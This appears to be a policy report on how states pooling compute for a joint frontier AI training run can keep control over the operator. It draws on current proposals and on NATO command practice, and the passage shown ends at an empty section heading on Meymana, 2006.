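# How states that pool computing power for AI can keep control over the operator that runs it

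## What states hand over when they pool computing power for AI

Several states (the contributing states) can train one advanced AI model together by pooling chips, sites, electricity, money, staff or access to suppliers. They leave the daily running of the machines to a lead operator, which may be a company, a state agency or a body they set up jointly. The state with the largest share, usually the operator's home, is the lead state. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, know of no direct precedent for such a project at the frontier of AI, so most of the evidence comes from older coalitions, above all NATO's military operations and the satellite organisation Intelsat. The practical question is how much say a state keeps over what the operator does with its share once it has handed it over.

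### What a frontier training run needs

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. Chips process huge amounts of text and other data, compare the model's output with what it should have produced, and adjust the weights slightly each time. Anyone with a usable copy of the finished weights can run the model on far fewer chips than training required. A frontier training run is a months-long computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. "Compute" is the field's term for the chips, data centres and electricity together.

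The amounts of computing power involved are large and growing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which drew more than 200 megawatts. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The performance chips deliver per dollar improves by only about 49 per cent a year, so developers mostly keep up by buying more chips and running them for longer, and the cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year.

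The chips also have to work together for the whole period. They share one calculation and constantly exchange intermediate results, so a group of chips that drops out can delay the rest. Operators save a copy of the weights at intervals so they can restart from the last copy after a failure.

In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) uses an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Training runs have since grown longer, but if a run is too long, a team that starts later with better chips and methods would overtake the team that started first. Epoch AI estimates that this limit is about nine months, with a plausible range of six to fourteen. It also believes that engineers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. If so, a state that joins a coalition late could contribute without waiting for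 the next model.

Besides chips and power, states need people who have built frontier AI before. Meta had plenty of compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues think this was partly because it had too few leading researchers.

### Why a state would share the cost

Most states cannot afford a leading AI cluster alone, or could not keep paying for one for long. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, and the cost of one leading training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is weak, and the cluster figures may well be too low. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Amazon and Anthropic data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, although that may include more than the hardware counted in the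 projection.

Sharing is attractive because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article based on the same memo, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Ten states can split the cost of training, and each can then run the model as much as it needs.

States also fear losing access to foreign AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to end all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on decisions in Washington. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

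Whether pooling is worthwhile depends on how far the best AI systems stay ahead of open or otherwise cheap alternatives, a gap that Winter-Levy and colleagues call the frontier premium. Nobody can forecast this gap well. If it stays small, a state can download a slightly older model and save billions. Abecassis and colleagues concede that some open models trail the closed ones by only about three months in certain capabilities, but they expect security agencies to block the release of stronger open models, which would widen the gap.

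It is also doubtful whether states outside the United States and China own enough computing power to pool. The Blueprint's chart, which Abecassis and colleagues drew from October 2025 data, gives the G7 countries other than the United States a combined 79,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as the standard unit). By the end of that year, the Abilene site alone had more chips than that, and they were of a newer type. The Blueprint's claim that a partnership could reach the frontier therefore depends on data centres that members have yet to build. A coalition that includes the United States has no such shortage, but its lead state is much more dominant.

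### What a state can put in, and what it keeps hold of

**Chips on the state's own soil** leave it with the most control. A government that hosts a data centre can inspect it, tax it, regulate it and, as a last resort, cut its electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would give a country some leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. They add that a host does not automatically control the models that others train on its territory. The chips in B's data centre may be doing one part of a calculation whose results the operator collects elsewhere.

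States also contribute sites and electricity, which in some countries are harder to secure than the money for chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting a data centre from approval to running chips takes about two years in the United States. A new data centre may wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany.

A state in that position may pay for chips abroad. It then holds title to the hardware and perhaps has a contract, but another government controls the building and the local courts. Abecassis and colleagues list the risks of foreign-controlled compute: the provider may tamper with the model, data may leak, and access may end if relations worsen. They are writing about hosts outside the partnership. A host inside it could physically do the same things, though it would have more to lose.

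The owner of a chip is not always the one who decides what it does. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. But OpenAI and Anthropic train the models. A lead operator could likewise run an entire project on hardware that the member states own.

States can contribute *money* more easily than anything else, but it is the hardest contribution to track. Once the operator has spent it on chips and electricity, the state that paid has nothing to take back, and its influence depends on the instalments it has not yet sent.

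*Staff* differ from the other contributions because they learn what the project is doing. A state whose engineers work inside the project may hear about a change of plan weeks before a formal report arrives. The engineers can also go home, though a few departures would rarely stop a run. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who now work for American companies, so it is a better measure of whom governments might try to recruit than of whom they could send.

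States can also contribute *access to the supply chain*. Many steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places those companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The best-known is ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider control over a step like this valuable in almost every future they examine. But it works slowly, because a state that stops exporting chipmaking machines doesn't affect chips already running in someone else's data centre. It threatens the next generation of chips, and the next training run matters a good deal to everyone involved because training compute is growing fivefold a year.

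### Who runs the project

A company brings experienced staff and can start quickly, but it also has shareholders, other customers and possibly its own models that compete with the joint one. States have used a company this way before. COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) similarly proposes that one or more companies develop the AI model under contract to a group of states.

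If a state agency runs the project, national motives largely replace commercial ones. The agency's staff owe obedience to one government, whose orders come first when it disagrees with the coalition. A joint body formally answers to all the members, but they must create it from scratch, and their disagreements can stall it. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to supervise an appointed leadership that is free to run operations, because slow consensus has hampered some earlier multinational projects. Forethought goes further and would let the United States run the project day to day, with partners influencing a small number of decisions.

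### The problem of delegation

In economists' terms, the contributing states are principals, which hand over a task, and the operator is their agent, which carries it out. Delegating has drawbacks, but the states have good reason to do it, since five governments cannot vote on every adjustment to a training run.

The operator knows more than the states do about how the pooled computing power is used. Its engineers choose the training data, monitor the run and test each saved copy of the weights. A government that hosts some of the chips can tell from the electricity meter that the machines are busy, but not whether they are training the agreed model or a military variant of it. Even complete logs would help only a state with people able to interpret them.

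The operator may also want different things from the member states. A company may want to release the model early to earn revenue, and a national agency may want a capability that the other members never agreed to. These conflicts do not require bad faith. An engineer who believes that two more weeks of training will help has a reason to continue without permission and apologize later.

Both problems get worse when the operator answers to several states. Suppose one member wants the model for its armed forces, another forbids military use, and a third mainly wants cheap access for its industry. An operator given contradictory instructions can follow the ones it prefers, but it will more probably obey the lead state, whose police and courts can reach its staff. Supervision also weakens, because a state that pays experts to watch the operator bears the whole expense but shares the benefit with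 every other member, so each has some reason to leave the job to the others.

AI adds a difficulty that a shared laboratory or a joint fleet does not have, because the valuable product is a file of model weights, which people can copy. A fleet shrinks when a state withdraws a ship, but if a state withdraws its chips after 90 days, the operator keeps the weights those chips helped produce.

### Four tests of control

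A contributing state has meaningful control to the extent that it can answer yes to these questions, with means it actually holds and in time for the answer to matter:

- Can it find out what the operator is doing? This covers the use of its own contribution and the use of the resulting model. On a run of a few months, an annual audit comes too late.
- Can it refuse? The modest version is to keep its own contribution out of a use it objects to, which military coalitions arrange through caveats and red cards (national limits set in advance, and a power to refuse a particular order). The stronger version is to stop the use altogether.
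- Can it take its contribution back? Chips may come back, and money already spent will not. Whether the state also leaves with a copy of the weights makes a large difference.
- Can it replace the operator? Dismissing a contractor is of little use if nobody else has the weights, the software and engineers who understand the run.

A state may do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a state that hosts many chips might be able to switch them off within minutes but not know when it should.

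### An invented coalition

Later examples use the following invented coalition. Five states agree to train one model in a 100-day run on 100,000 chips of the kind installed at Abilene. State A hosts the operator. For each state, the last column shows how long the run would take if its chips were missing from the first day.

| State | Contribution | Power drawn | Run without its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
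| A | The operator's home; 60,000 chips | over 120 MW | 250 days |
| B | 25,000 chips | over 50 MW | 133 days |
| C | 15,000 chips | over 30 MW | 118 days |
| D | Money only | none | 100 days |
| E | Access to chipmaking equipment | none | 100 days |

The durations assume that the work divides evenly among the chips. In practice, sites far apart lose some time to communication, so Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep a small advantage.

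B and C give up valuable computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, the whole pool could earn about $1.3 billion in 100 days, and B's quarter of the pool could earn about $330 million.

The table also shows that the members depend on one another unevenly. If B and C stayed out, A could finish on its own chips in about 167 days. Without A, B and C would need 250 days, close to the point where Epoch AI thinks a run stops being worthwhile, and they would first have to find another operator. Once the operator has its chips and money, D and E cannot delay this run, but E gains leverage when the members start ordering hardware for the next one.

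## AI coalitions and proposals in 2025 and 2026

No coalition of states appears to have trained a frontier model on pooled compute by November 2026. Governments have signed declarations on AI supply chains, planned data centres together and, in Europe, set up a joint body that buys supercomputers. None of these arrangements lets members jointly decide the purpose of a frontier training run or when to stop it, and the designs that would allow this have been proposed but not implemented.

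### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the number had grown to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The only passage in the *Pax Silica Declaration* that touches on joint training of AI models encourages partnerships on technologies including frontier models and compute. The signatories also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Neither passage requires them to share chips. The declaration contains no voting rule, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), calls it non-binding.

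Members of Pax Silica contribute minerals, factories, ports and investment. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) reports that the State Department has announced a $250 million fund for the initiative and that the partners plan a 4,000-acre economic zone in the Philippines. Projects like these will have their own investors and managers, but Pax Silica has no lead operator of the kind this report examines, because its members don't share a computing system.

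Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on what they want to protect, including critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks, and sensitive technology, meaning goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed so far would cover policy, adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and the security of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

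The signatories mostly want protection against outsiders. A finished set of model weights would probably count as sensitive technology, so they share an interest in stopping a rival from stealing it. They have not agreed on what they may do with each other's contributions, which is the harder problem for a state whose chips are part of a joint run. The working group on security could take this up once its members have resources to pool.

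The ten signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, two important members that are home to bottlenecks in chipmaking. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, home of ASML, as a member of Pax Silica, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts Taiwan as one. Bean also relays the criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but still considers it the best placed of its kind.

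Washington wants exclusivity from its partners. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. The letter would tell them they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026). Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department has since told the press that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI, Business Standard reports.

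The word "substantively" can be interpreted broadly. Kazakhstan joined both groups within about three weeks. Singapore, which signed in San Francisco, says it is also considering joining China's World AI Cooperation Organisation.

The American position matters to contributing states even though none have pooled anything yet. A state has more bargaining power over the terms of a joint project if it could take its minerals, sites or money elsewhere, and the demand for exclusivity makes that harder. The demand is implicitly aimed at China, but a frontier model that allies built without the United States might also look like a competing vision. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington could see such an independent group as a challenge to its national security and could offer members separate deals to pull them away.

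### The UAE-US campus

The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in 2025, according to The National. That is enough electricity for about 2.5 million chips, if each uses roughly two kilowatts, as at Abilene.

The Emirates provide the site and the power. Under the plan OpenAI announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The chips are American designs, and the US government decides whether their makers may export them.

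The two states therefore look more like a landlord and a tenant's home government than members of a coalition. The Emirates have a host's usual powers over the buildings, including cutting off the electricity, but no automatic say over what an American company trains there. Their joint AI working group with the United States first met in April 2026, but nothing in The National's account suggests that it would decide what companies train there. If the operators mostly use the campus to run finished models, a power cut would interrupt the service but leave the model weights intact.

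### EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories

Europe's arrangement, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), is the only existing one of the three in which states vote. The EU, participating states and private members use it to pay for supercomputers and make them available to users. In January 2026 the EU's governments amended EuroHPC's founding law so that it could also support "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to develop very large AI models and serve them to many users.

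According to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), even the most advanced of Europe's current AI factories will mainly suit mid-range models. The next generation of frontier models would need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful factory has.

A state that wants a gigafactory on its territory commits in advance to pay its share. The EU adds money, and other members must at least match any extra EU contribution. A consortium, which can include private companies, builds the site and chooses an entity to run it. The consortium's coordinator, which must be headquartered in the EU and under European control, signs a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. So the members control the operator largely by limiting who can become the operator. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) notes two more such limits,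 a majority-ownership rule for consortia and a ban on "high-risk vendors" in the supply chain.

This is a fairly good deal for a state that cares about control, because the chips it pays for stay on its own soil, but its money is less secure. A government could pay with grants from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund only if it fully and irrevocably transferred them to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. If EuroHPC then funded other sites, the state could not take the money back. It could still have EuroHPC spend the money on the state's own site, or on another AI or quantum project in its national recovery plan, but the EU would not add its share.

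EuroHPC's Governing Board chooses which gigafactories to fund. While negotiating the amendment, governments adjusted participating states' voting rights on the board to fit its new gigafactory tasks, according to a Council of the EU (2025) note on the compromise text. They also tightened the conditions for consortium members from non-participating states. The board's votes can direct a great deal of money, but they concern facilities and access to them. The law treats a gigafactory as a service for users, and a company that obtains time on the machines chooses its own model. A state could therefore help select the site and pay for part of it without having any say over a training run there.

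The EU can also influence a gigafactory more directly by owning a share of its computing time, which it can pass on to European start-ups. As owner, the EU can decide who gets that time and could in principle attach conditions to its use.

The amendment also provides for a single gigafactory with sites in several member states. If a consortium built one and used all its sites for the same run, Europe would be in a similar position to states B and C in the invented coalition, with one operator working across borders. The hosting agreement would then have to settle what happens when one government wants its site to stop and the others do not.

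### What states have trained together

Smaller efforts exist. The EU and its member states run initiatives to develop joint AI models, but they only have access to mid-range machines. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which Abecassis and colleagues cite, brings supercomputing centres and research laboratories together to develop very large models for science. Its members are institutions rather than governments, so it shows that such centres can cooperate but is little evidence of what governments would accept.

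A technical collaboration between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol is more relevant to control. The two institutions are working on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends the others only its changes to the model. Abecassis and colleagues think this lets countries pool compute without depending on one operator, while each keeps full control of its data and machines. It would help with the test of whether a state can take back its contribution, because a state could disconnect its own site at any time, though the shared model would retain what it had learned from that site's data. Nobody has yet shown that several governments' data centres can train a frontier model this way.

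### Four proposals for a joint project

The four main proposals differ most on who would be in charge.

**The Oxford Martin blueprint** (November 2025), by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition with no lead state. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and infrastructure that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. They would supervise an appointed leadership, which would run the work at a few core facilities. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and those that contributed more would get greater access to the model and greater licensing rights. This follows the practice of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

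The main reason for states to accept this is guaranteed access to a frontier model that no foreign government could switch off. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a group with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from others. That seems right, but the same differences could make it harder to stop the operator if stopping it takes a joint decision. The memo deliberately leaves such rules to the founders, so it is difficult to say how much control a member would have.

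The United States also has leverage over the project, despite being outside it. According to the memo's notes, computing power for frontier AI in practice means chips produced by American companies, and the plan assumes continued access to them. A partnership of bridge powers could protect its members from losing access to an American model but still be unable to train its own next model if Washington stopped chip exports.

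**Haydn Belfield**, a Cambridge researcher, suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States lead its allies and AI companies in joint frontier training runs at highly secure facilities. He argues that by 2030 a single run could need 5 gigawatts, as much as the whole planned Abu Dhabi campus, and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford that. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever larger runs or if distributed training improved a lot.

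Allies would join mainly to get chips. Belfield combines the project with a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with internationally certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. He also expects a joint project to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. But needing chips weakens an ally's position after it joins, because it will hesitate to block a decision by the government that controls their export.

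Under his plan, the partners would start with a pilot project and increase their investment gradually, depending on the results. This would let contributing states see how the operator behaves, and whether they get the information they were promised, before they have spent most of their money.

**William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"** (January 2026) also proposes an American-led project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States would supervise the contractors day to day. Its partners would influence the few large decisions through weighted votes, backed by shutdown switches and divided keys to the model weights.

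MacAskill's case for accepting a limited say is that the likely alternative is an American project in which the partners have none. This gives them a reason to sign almost any offer, but it doesn't explain why the United States would make a generous one. For that, his argument depends on the partners having something Washington wants, such as their place in the chip supply chain.

**The Open Global Investment model**, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025, would have private companies, rather than states, develop and operate AI. Investors from many countries, including governments, could buy shares in these companies. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and follow rules set by their host country's government, and new safeguards would make it harder for that government to expropriate foreign shareholders.

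Bostrom expects this to be easier to accept than a new international body, because shares and company law already exist and the companies could keep working. Foreign states would get a return on their money and a shareholder's vote. This might well be an improvement for a state like D in the invented coalition, which contributes only money, since it could sell its shares. It offers less to B, because a host that exchanged its chips for a small shareholding would lose its physical hold on the run and get a vote that larger shareholders could easily defeat. The foreign shareholders would also depend on the home government's restraint, since it would still be the regulator.

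Under the two American-led plans, the United States would probably have little reason to share control with its partners. In the invented coalition, A's partners shorten its run by only 67 days. That would help A in a race, but probably not enough for A to give up control over the finished model in return. The partners would have to offer something A cannot get by waiting. The blueprint's members have better reasons to share control because they depend on each other more equally, but it is much less certain that they would end up with a frontier model at all.

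### Should middle powers pool frontier training?

Neither the supporters nor the sceptics think that a middle power can match the United States alone, and both take the risk of a cut-off seriously. They disagree about whether a joint model would arrive in time, whether it would be worth the money, and whether the coalition would hold together.

Cost estimates vary widely. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wants middle powers to build their own frontier models together. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Tom Reed's write-up of an interview, reports his estimate that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, which he does not consider absurd for the G7 without the United States. That is about 24 times what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster of 2028 to cost, but Leicht is pricing a whole programme,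 while the memo's figure covers the hardware of one cluster. A government that joined on the basis of the smaller figure would greatly underestimate the cost of such a programme.

Speed is a problem too. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That date looks optimistic, because the EU's governments were still creating the legal basis for the gigafactories in January 2026, and a new data centre in Germany or the Netherlands can wait years for a grid connection. Even if Europe met that deadline, each site would have about as many chips as Abilene was already running in December 2025.

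In a Carnegie paper of October 2026, Winter-Levy and colleagues argue more generally for caution. They sort possible futures by how fast AI advances and how large the frontier premium turns out to be. They complain that few governments or analysts consider the full range of these futures before backing a strategy, and they include pooling among the strategies. If the premium is small, a coalition would gain little from the money it spends.

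Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a "Chokepoint World" in which progress is fast and the premium is large. A joint model would be most valuable there but also hardest to build. The leading companies have learned to stop others from training cheaper models on their outputs, they guard their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues think some middle powers would do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

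This objection to pooling is serious but not decisive. Only a few countries have a company like ASML, and creating one takes many years. For a state without one, a share in a joint project may be the only leverage it can buy. Winter-Levy and colleagues also expect American restrictions to become more aggressive if progress accelerates, which is the danger that the blueprint's supporters want to insure against.

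In its September 2026 paper, Brookings also favours pooling, but with an emphasis on physical and industrial AI. It wants middle powers to share whatever needs scale, either within Pax Silica or alongside it. Many of them already have strong manufacturers, so they would be building on an advantage. This cooperation would also require less of its members, because a group that shares factory data or robotics research does not need to entrust one operator with a single, extremely valuable file. However, its members would still depend on others for the most capable general models.

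Others doubt that the attempt makes sense. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* describes the frontier as a race that middle powers "were never going to win" and sees some freedom in not having to try. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Business Standard that perhaps only the United States and China can build the very largest models. The same article reports that the latest model from the French company Mistral outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, which suggests that a middle power can get fairly close to the frontier. But Mistral did this without a coalition, so its success is weak evidence for pooling.

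The coalition might also break up before it trained a model. Stanford FSI points to serious collective action problems among middle powers, because each would like the others to pay, and American offers of separate deals would make this worse. A government that can get good access to American models on its own has less reason to keep paying for a joint one.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics about the next few years. The project lacks the money and most of the machines it needs, and the states concerned have not agreed on who would run it. The case for pooling would be stronger if Washington repeated its June 2026 cut-off and kept it in place for longer. Governments might then accept a model somewhat behind the frontier if nobody outside the coalition could take it away.

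## Military command: limited transfer, national limits and vetoes

Most proposals for joint AI projects leave open how a member could refuse a particular use of what it has contributed. NATO faces this question in every operation. It has very few forces of its own, so its commanders rely on soldiers, ships and aircraft lent by governments that want a say in how the alliance uses them. These governments therefore lend NATO only part of the authority over a unit and keep the rest.

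### How a state lends troops to NATO

The newest rules are in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025). An operation begins with a political decision by the North Atlantic Council, where all member states decide by consensus. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the general who runs NATO's operations, then collects offers of troops.

No government has to contribute anything to a NATO operation. *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of a 2014 book by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, attributes this to the need for consensus. Reluctant governments let an operation go ahead because they can stay out of it, and they would vote against most missions if they had to take part.

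A government that does offer troops can limit what they do, where they do it and for how long. For example, it might lend a battalion for six months to guard one airport. States outside NATO can also contribute troops. Before those troops join, a certification process establishes the military or political limits they will operate under, and SACEUR receives a report on how suitable they are.

Each government formally transfers authority over its troops to SACEUR only after the Council issues a directive to carry out the operation and SACEUR's command activates the forces. The transfer takes place either at an assembly area or where the troops embark. Until then, the government controls its troops and is responsible for training them.

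SACEUR delegates authority to the commanders below him. No commander can pass on more authority than he received, so a limit that a government sets at the start binds every commander in the chain. If a state has lent its battalion only to guard an airport, SACEUR cannot authorise a subordinate to send it on a raid. He can, however, change the terms of the authority he has delegated, or withdraw it mid-mission.

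A national chain of command often continues alongside NATO's, and soldiers remain subject to their own state's discipline and administration. A battalion commander therefore takes tasks from a NATO general but can be punished by a national one.

The order of these steps lets the contributing state see the plan before it hands anything over. A government that used recovery-fund grants for Europe's AI gigafactories did not have this advantage.

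### What each degree of command allows

NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's most general doctrine, defines several degrees of authority over troops. These are the main ones:

| Degree | What the commander may do | What the commander may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on every aspect of operations and administration | Nothing is off limits within the national service, but no NATO commander holds this authority over lent troops |
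| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces and delegate lower degrees of authority | Run the troops' administration |
| Operational control | Deploy units and direct them in specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place | Use parts of a unit separately, or control its administration or supplies |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks that serve a mission set by a higher authority | Choose a different mission |
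| Tactical control | Direct movements in detail, usually locally | Decide what the movements are for |

States normally transfer operational command or operational control. Suppose a state lends a battalion that includes a company of engineers, and the NATO commander needs engineers in another town. With operational control, he can send the whole battalion if the task falls within the agreed limits, but not the engineers alone. Operational command would let him reassign them.

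Operational command also lets SACEUR use the troops anywhere in his area, while operational control restricts him to the strategic plan that the Council approved. Under operational control, he must also keep the unit intact unless its state agrees otherwise, partly because the parts of a unit often depend on each other for supplies and support.

An AI coalition could borrow this distinction. If state B in the hypothetical coalition lent its 25,000 chips under something like operational control, the operator could use them for the agreed training run but would not be allowed to set 5,000 aside for another model. A breach would be harder for B to notice than for an army, because the soldiers in an engineer company would know if they had been sent to another town.

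### How a state takes its troops back

Many transfers end without anyone revoking them, because the agreed period runs out or the mission is over. Governments also set deadlines at home. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, had to renew the mandate for German troops in Afghanistan every year. Under a deadline like this, the troops come home if politicians cannot agree.

A state can also step in before the deadline, because it has kept full command. The American general Wesley Clark, who was NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe during the Kosovo war of 1999, wrote in his memoir that nations "had the right to override orders at any time". A state does not have to convince the coalition that its reason is good.

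Governments used this power before NATO existed. Early in 1942 Winston Churchill ordered two Australian divisions that had been fighting in the Middle East to the Dutch East Indies, without asking Australia's government. The Australian prime minister, John Curtin, wanted them to defend Australia against Japan, and according to *NATO at War* he got his way after heated arguments. Australia took back its troops even though it faced a serious threat and badly needed its allies.

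United Nations peacekeeping follows a similar pattern. The UN has no standing army, so governments lend it contingents. Its force commander directs their operations under the Security Council's mandate, while each government remains responsible for its soldiers' pay and discipline. National limits also apply. Canadian soldiers in the UN mission in Croatia could use their weapons only after deliberately putting themselves in danger. In Bosnia, Canadian troops left Srebrenica before the Dutch arrived because they foresaw what would happen and knew that Canadian and UN restrictions would prevent them from responding.

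### Caveats, red cards and calls home

A **caveat** is a restriction that a government places on its troops in advance. In Afghanistan, many caveats confined a contingent to its own sector or required it to get permission before leaving. Others allowed troops to defend themselves but not to attack, or barred them from operating at night, in snow or alongside troops from certain countries. Some prevented commanders from splitting a battalion into the small groups needed to fight an insurgency.

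Governments normally tell the coalition about their official caveats, which lets planners work around them. NATO wrote its early plan for Afghanistan broadly enough for states to opt out of particular missions. Unwritten caveats cause more trouble because a commander may discover them only when he asks for help and is refused. Violence in the town of Mitrovica after Kosovo declared independence in 2008 may have exposed several unwritten caveats.

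Officers also spoke of "soft caveats", limits that units impose on themselves because they fear a political row at home. More than one senior commander called unstated caveats "insidious". Unstated limits would be a problem in an AI project too, because an operator can plan for a site that openly refuses military work but not for one whose managers quietly avoid it.

A government can achieve much the same by withholding equipment. During the Kosovo war, the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania. NATO's commanders considered them the most useful weapon against Serb ground forces. The Clinton administration, which did not want a ground war, insisted on demanding training for the crews, delayed the ground spotters they needed, and never authorised the helicopters to operate in Kosovo or Serbia.

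**A red card** covers situations that nobody foresaw. Each contingent has an officer, usually its most senior, who can tell the coalition commander that his country will not carry out a particular order. He may object that the order is illegal, reckless or against his country's interests. Pilots usually have this power too, because conditions on the ground can change while they are in the air. During the Libyan operation of 2011, British aircraft abandoned bombing missions because civilians were in the area.

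**A call home** follows when the officer's instructions do not settle the matter. In early 2004 officials in Ottawa sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer requests from Canadian commanders in Kabul. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led the NATO effort there, occasionally had to find other troops while he waited. Another Canadian general said that Ottawa almost always approved his requests, often immediately, so the rule's main drawback was the occasional long delay.

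Even the lead state's officers have to consult their own government. In January 2002, American commanders in Bosnia asked Washington whether they should detain six terrorism suspects whom the Bosnian government had to release. The answer took a couple of days, which gave protesters time to gather outside the prison.

From 2005, Canada instead usually let its commanders act first and inform Ottawa afterwards. Brigadier General David Fraser described his dealings with headquarters as "notification, not approval". An AI coalition would also have to choose between requiring approval and requiring only notification. In a 100-day training run, waiting a day for approval would be tolerable for a large decision, such as whether to begin training the model for military use. It would not work for adjustments that engineers make several times a day, which a contributing state could realistically expect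 only to be told about.

### Pristina airport, 1999

The best-known refusal came at the end of the Kosovo air campaign. On 12 June 1999 a Russian unit that had been serving in Bosnia moved to take Pristina's airport before NATO could. Clark feared that Russia would claim a sector of Kosovo and that NATO would lose control of the mission. He ordered the leading British troops to block the runways so that Russian reinforcements could not land.

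James Blunt, who commanded the leading British unit, questioned the order because it went far beyond the expected mission. General Sir Mike Jackson, his British superior, supported him and told Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you."

Clark was Jackson's superior in NATO, but he recognised that Jackson "remained under his national command authority". He therefore appealed to General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of Britain's armed forces. Guthrie did not overrule Jackson, and the British troops left the runways open.

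In principle, a red card only keeps one country's troops out of an operation. Jackson's refusal stopped the whole plan because the British troops were the ones in position to carry it out. If an American unit had been equally well placed, Clark could have used it instead. A refusal has the most effect when no one else can take the refusing state's place in time. In the invented coalition, B's refusal would slow the run but not end it.

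An officer on the ground uses the red card, but it belongs to the state, so Jackson also needed his own government's support. If Guthrie had sided with Clark, Jackson would have had to disobey London as well as NATO to refuse the order.

### Meymana, 2006

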